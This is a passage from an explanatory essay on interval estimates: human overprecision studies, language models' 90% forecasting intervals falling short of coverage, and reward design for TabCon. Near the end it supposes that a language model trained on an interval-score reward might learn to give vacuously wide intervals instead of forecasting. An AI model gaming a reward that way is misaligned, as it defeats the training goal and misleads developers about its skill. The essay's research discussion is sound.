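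Some questions have no formal model. Suppose a historian says that a particular war had a 20% to 60% chance of happening even without the assassination that preceded it. A colleague could describe a sequence of events that fits the documents and makes the war almost inevitable, which would be an informal witness against the upper limit. But no equations determine whether the story fits, so the evaluator would have to rely on her own judgment or that of other historians.

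## What do people and language models do when asked for intervals?

Most experiments on interval answers don't pay participants according to a scoring rule. The experimenter asks for, say, 95% intervals and counts how often they contain the correct number. People's intervals are usually much too narrow. In a classic study by Alpert and Raiffa, which Yaniv and Foster describe in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), students' 98% intervals missed the correct answer 42% of the time. The students may have been overconfident, or may have given the kind of answer that listeners usually want.

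### Which estimates do listeners prefer?

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, ran three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. In one, participants saw two estimates of the number of UN member countries in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and learned that the correct number was 159. Only the second estimate contains it, but 90% of participants preferred the first.

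At the 90% level, the interval score also favors the first estimate. Its penalty is 10 for width plus 20 × 9 = 180 for the miss, a total of 190. The second estimate's penalty is 250, all for width. The second estimate scores better only if the requested level is above 92.5%.

The rankings supported a model that adds a penalty for inaccuracy to a penalty for width. Yaniv and Foster measure inaccuracy by the "normalized error", which is the distance from the interval's midpoint to the truth, divided by the interval's width. It is about 1.5 for the estimate "120 to 140" and 14 for "130 to 132". Both midpoints are nearly 30 countries off, but the second estimate claimed much more precision. For the other penalty, the logarithm of the width is a good approximation to how people judge informativeness, according to Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*.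 With that choice, an interval of width *g* whose midpoint is a distance *e* from the truth has the loss

*e*/*g* + *k* ln *g*,

where *k* is the weight on width.

Suppose an answerer expects her midpoint to be off by *E* on average. Widening her interval by a small amount *d* lowers the first term by *Ed*/*g*² and raises the second by *kd*/*g*. The two effects balance when *g* = *E*/*k*, so her best width is proportional to her expected error. If her uncertainty doubles, her interval should double in width, and her chance of a hit stays the same. For a normal belief, that chance depends only on *k*:

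| Weight on width (*k*) | Best width, in standard deviations | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 3.3 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 31% |

Under this formula, a person who prefers "140 to 150" to "50 to 300" must have a *k* above 0.41. If she applies the same weight to her own estimates, her intervals will contain the truth at most about 66% of the time, even if she knows exactly how uncertain she is.

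The formula describes preferences and would make a poor scoring rule. The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern point out that it can favor an interval the answerer knows is wrong. If she knows the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and *k* is 1, then no report has a lower expected loss than "2.5 to 7.5".

### Intervals that miss half the time

In their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster moved from studying listeners to studying the people who answer. They asked three groups of people 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the date of the first transatlantic flight, and requested a different kind of interval from each group.

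| Request | People | Intervals that contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mark an interval on one of several scales, from coarse to fine, as if a friend had asked | 44 | 55% |
| Give a 95% interval | 43 | 43% |
| Give a best guess, plus or minus the expected error | 44 | 45% |

The request for 95% did not produce significantly wider intervals than the other two requests. The first group's higher hit rate came from a scale that consisted of one interval covering every possible answer. Without that scale, the group's hit rate was 46%.

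The median person in the second group would have needed to make every interval 17 times as wide to reach 95%, and nobody could have reached it with a factor below 5. If errors had followed a bell curve, a factor of about 3.5 would have been enough to get from 43% to 95%. The factor had to be much larger because some answers were wildly wrong, with the truth more than ten interval widths from the midpoint in 5.5% of cases. Widening every interval by the same factor would make most of them too wide to be useful so that a few more could contain the truth. At a factor of 17, an estimate of 200 to 260 million for the US population would become a range that starts below zero.

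The widths were still informative about error. For the average person, the correlation between log width and log error was between 0.71 and 0.82. In the first group, hit rates ranged from 37% to 56% on all scales except the one-interval scale, whereas using the same scale for every question would have produced rates from 5% on the finest to 67% on the second coarsest. The formula predicts this pattern because it makes width proportional to expected error. Yaniv and Foster suggest reading an intuitive interval as a sign of how large the error is likely to be, so that a historian who names a decade may well be off by a decade but seldom by a century.

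### Overconfident, or trying to be useful?

Ackerman and Goldsmith tested whether people knowingly give answers that are too precise. They asked 24 psychology students 40 questions, half moderately hard and half very hard. The students could make their intervals as wide as they liked and were told to be as helpful as possible to a friend. After each answer, they rated the chance that it was correct.

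| | Moderately hard questions | Very hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 71% | 60% |
| Answers that were correct | 63% | 37% |

Students who felt less sure about a question could have widened their intervals until they were as confident as usual, but many did not. Ackerman and Goldsmith used each student's choices to estimate the lowest confidence that student normally accepted, which averaged about 70%. For very hard questions, 45% or 56% of answers fell below the student's own threshold, depending on the estimation method, compared with 27% or 35% for moderately hard questions. A second experiment omitted the confidence ratings from this stage and found the same pattern of widths and accuracy, so the students had not been using low ratings to excuse risky answers.

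Ackerman and Goldsmith conclude that people want to be reasonably sure of their answer, but also want to avoid one so wide that it sounds ridiculous. When no answer meets both standards, they often give one they aren't reasonably sure of. Allowing them to say "don't know" can keep them from having to choose between the two standards.

Overconfidence contributed too. On the very hard questions, the students' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 23 points and fell short of their usual threshold by about half that much.

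Dorst and Mandelkern argue that narrow intervals can be reasonable. In their view, people who hear a request for a 90% interval make a guess, which trades the chance of being right against the number of alternatives it rules out, much as Levi's inquirer does. They cite three findings:

- In one study, 99% intervals were no wider, statistically, than 75% intervals.
- In another, people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated that only six of them were correct.
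- In a third, 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave them directly, and 57% when people gave each endpoint separately.

The third finding fits their theory because the wording changes which answers are informative. If the question is "What range is the UK's population in?", "60 to 80 million" excludes more values than "50 to 100 million". But if the question is which number is almost certainly below the true population, "60 million" is no more informative than "50 million", so there is no longer pressure to give a narrow interval.

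The same finding also limits how much the theory can explain. Asking for the endpoints separately removed the supposed reason for narrow intervals, but it raised coverage by only 18 points, leaving more than half of the original 41-point shortfall.

One reader of their essay objected that people would still be irrational if they understood what a 90% interval was, could give one, were paid for good calibration, and gave a narrower one anyway. Dorst replied that most studies do not pay people in a way that makes honest answers their best strategy, and he was unsure whether any payment scheme does this for intervals.

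The interval score is such a payment, at least for equal-tailed intervals and people who want to minimize their expected loss. The incentive would also be strong. For a standard normal belief and a request for 95%, the expected loss is 4.7 for the honest interval and 15.3 for an interval with 43% coverage. If an experimenter explained the score, paid people by it, and saw their intervals widen to the requested coverage, the desire to be informative would be the better explanation. If the intervals stayed narrow, overconfidence would be. Dorst's second reply would complicate that reading, though. He suggested that the small sums experimenters pay may not make it worthwhile for people to override a habit that serves them well in conversation.

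### Language models on forecasting questions

Language models also give ranges without being asked for them. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027, it gave a best guess of 4.76 million and added a plausible range of 4.52 to 4.96 million. To test such ranges, they collected 1,000 questions from news articles whose answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. One question was how many deaths authorities would confirm in the crash of Air India flight 171 (the answer was 260).

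In the main test, eleven models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before giving a 90% interval. The instructions told them to use wide intervals if they found nothing relevant. All eleven fell short of 90% coverage. These are some of the results:

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
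| Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

The models overreached, as people do. Within the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families, newer generations had better coverage, so models released since the April 2026 test may do better.

Qin and Andriushchenko also computed the average interval score on a logarithmic scale, which was 7.32 for GPT-5.4 and 7.00 for Opus 4.6. Both scores are poor. If the logarithms are natural, a forecaster could have matched GPT-5.4 by always reporting a range from 1/39 of her best guess to 39 times it, as long as the range always contained the true value.

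Large misses probably account for much of the total. An interval that misses by a factor of 10 incurs a penalty of 46. If one interval in 20 missed by a factor of 1,000, perhaps because the model confused thousands with millions, those misses alone would add 6.9 to the average. The models did worst on large numbers. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it was above 100,000. Gemini 3 Pro's average score on values above 100,000 was 23.7. The logarithmic scale already adjusts for the size of the numbers, so the models' errors on large numbers were also proportionally larger.

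It is harder to tell whether any model also gave needlessly wide answers. Sonnet 4.5's moderate coverage and poor score could come from wide intervals that still missed, as Qin and Andriushchenko infer, or from narrow intervals with very large misses. All the models tended to give wider intervals when their estimates were less accurate, as Yaniv and Foster found in people.

*FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) applies the interval score to 80% intervals for stock returns. Its pilot covers 33 forecasts for three stocks on a single trading day. It reports coverage of 81% to 83% for models that made three forecasts each, but coverage over three forecasts can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so these figures are no evidence that the models were well calibrated.

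### What changes a model's intervals?

Naming a confidence level in the instructions helped. Without one, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, and its score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44. Opus 4.6 showed a similar difference.

Qin and Andriushchenko also asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. The models widened their intervals as the level rose, but by too little, so the shortfall in coverage grew. The average scores of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 still improved at higher levels. If the penalty for misses followed the requested level, as the formula requires, it was four times as large per unit of miss at 95% as at 80%. In that case, these two models would have scored better on average at 80% if they had given their 95% intervals instead.

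More reasoning had mixed effects. In this test, the models received a short background text and could not search.

| Model | Coverage, low effort | Coverage, high effort | Score, low effort | Score, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 7.45 | 6.74 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 72.7% | 8.35 | 7.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | 65.0% | 8.62 | 8.29 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 76.0% | 7.43 | 7.42 |

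With 1,000 questions, each coverage figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so only the change for Opus 4.5 is clearly too large to be easily explained by chance.

Access to the search tool helped weaker models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 most. Two stronger models, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, had lower coverage with the tool than with the background text alone. GPT-5.1's coverage was 74.6% with the tool and 76.0% to 78.4% without it, depending on the reasoning effort. Sonnet 4.5's was 68.0% with the tool and 69.9% to 72.7% without it. Across all models, coverage fell from about 86% on questions that took one round of searching to 65% on those that took five. Models probably search longer when a question is hard, so the extra searching may not have caused this decline.

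The instructions in the main test never mentioned the interval score, so the results show only how models answer by default. The models might answer differently if the instructions explained the penalties.

### A reward with six parts

Ye, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?*, trained a model called TabCon with a reward for good intervals, but it reads tables of data instead of text. TabCon estimates an average, such as the mean recovery time of patients with a given age and weight, and puts a confidence interval around it. The training data are simulated, so the true average is known.

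TabCon has three components that predict how large the estimation error is likely to be. A general component learned from all the simulated datasets. A second learned mainly from datasets on which the general component's intervals were too narrow, and a third from those on which they were too wide. A "router" then decides how to combine two of the three for each new dataset. Ye and colleagues trained the router by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out choices and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. The reward has six parts:

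| Part | What it does | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Rewards intervals shorter than the general component's | Needless caution |
| Weighted interval score | Rewards a better score than the general component's | Shorter intervals that miss by a lot |
| Coverage | Penalizes coverage too far above or below the requested level | Systematic overreach or vacuity |
| Tail balance | Penalizes too many misses on either side | Intervals that sit too high or too low |
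| Worst cases | Gives extra weight to the datasets with the most severe undercoverage | A good average that hides very bad intervals |
| Excess width | Penalizes widening by more than 0%, 3% or 25%, depending on the difficulty of the dataset | Buying coverage with more width than necessary |

The last penalty shrinks by up to three quarters when coverage is too low, since some widening is then justified.

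The weighted interval score is proper by itself, but adding a separate reward for short intervals changes which interval scores best. Suppose a reward penalized width once through the interval score and again at the same rate. By the earlier argument about moving an endpoint, the best interval would leave twice as much probability outside each endpoint, so a request for a 90% interval would produce an 80% one. TabCon's coverage and worst-case penalties favor wider intervals. The worst-case penalty also discourages covering every easy question and giving up on the hard ones.

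The table compares TabCon's 95% intervals with those of its strongest competitor, a method called AMP that simulates additional data many times.

| Test data | TabCon coverage | TabCon width | AMP coverage | AMP width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, similar to the training data | 95.5% | 2.68 | 93.7% | 3.96 |
| Simulated, of new kinds | 95.3% | 1.93 | 93.5% | 2.07 |
| Simulated, deliberately difficult | 95.6% | 1.86 | 97.3% | 3.27 |
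| Real inputs with simulated outcomes | 96.5% | 1.07 | 98.2% | 2.41 |

TabCon also widened its intervals appropriately when the target coverage was higher. On the first kind of data, its coverage was 90.6% when the target was 90% and 99.2% when the target was 99%, and its average interval width rose from 2.06 to 4.32. Its coverage was less reliable on individual datasets, ranging from 92.3% to 99.4% for 95% intervals on the 13 datasets with real inputs.

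It is unclear how much of this success is due to the reward. Average coverage was already close to the target before reinforcement learning, although it was too high or too low for several kinds of data. Ye and colleagues show that the final system corrected such errors for six selected kinds. They report only coverage for that comparison, so the effect on interval width is unknown, and they did not test the effect of removing each part of the reward.

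### Would the same training work for language models and bounds?

TabCon's router can only mix components that no longer change, so it could not have drifted to a single point or a vacuous interval. A language model writes its own endpoints, so it could drift to either.

Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their logarithmic interval score as a reward for training language models, but they did not try it. The score is proper, so a model that learned to maximize its expected reward would report honest quantiles. Earlier in training, though, it might learn to give very wide intervals. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 23.7 on questions with true values above 100,000, where lower scores are better. The interval from 1,000 to 1 trillion is nearly useless, but it would have scored 20.7, its logarithmic width, whenever it contained the true value. A developer would have to track width and coverage separately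 during training to see whether a model had learned to forecast large numbers or only to widen its intervals.

None of these experiments trained a model to report identified sets. Bellot and Dhir's network comes closest, since it learned from simulated causal models, but its training did not reward it for matching the ends of the set. TabCon's reward would need changes for this task, because it depends on whether an interval contains the one true value in each simulation, not on whether it contains every value the evidence leaves open.

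A developer could instead compute the identified set for each simulated trial and train the model with penalties for omission and surplus. The harder test would then be problems for which the developer has no formula, since the model might have learned only the formula for trials with two treatments and two outcomes, rather than how to reason about what the evidence leaves open.
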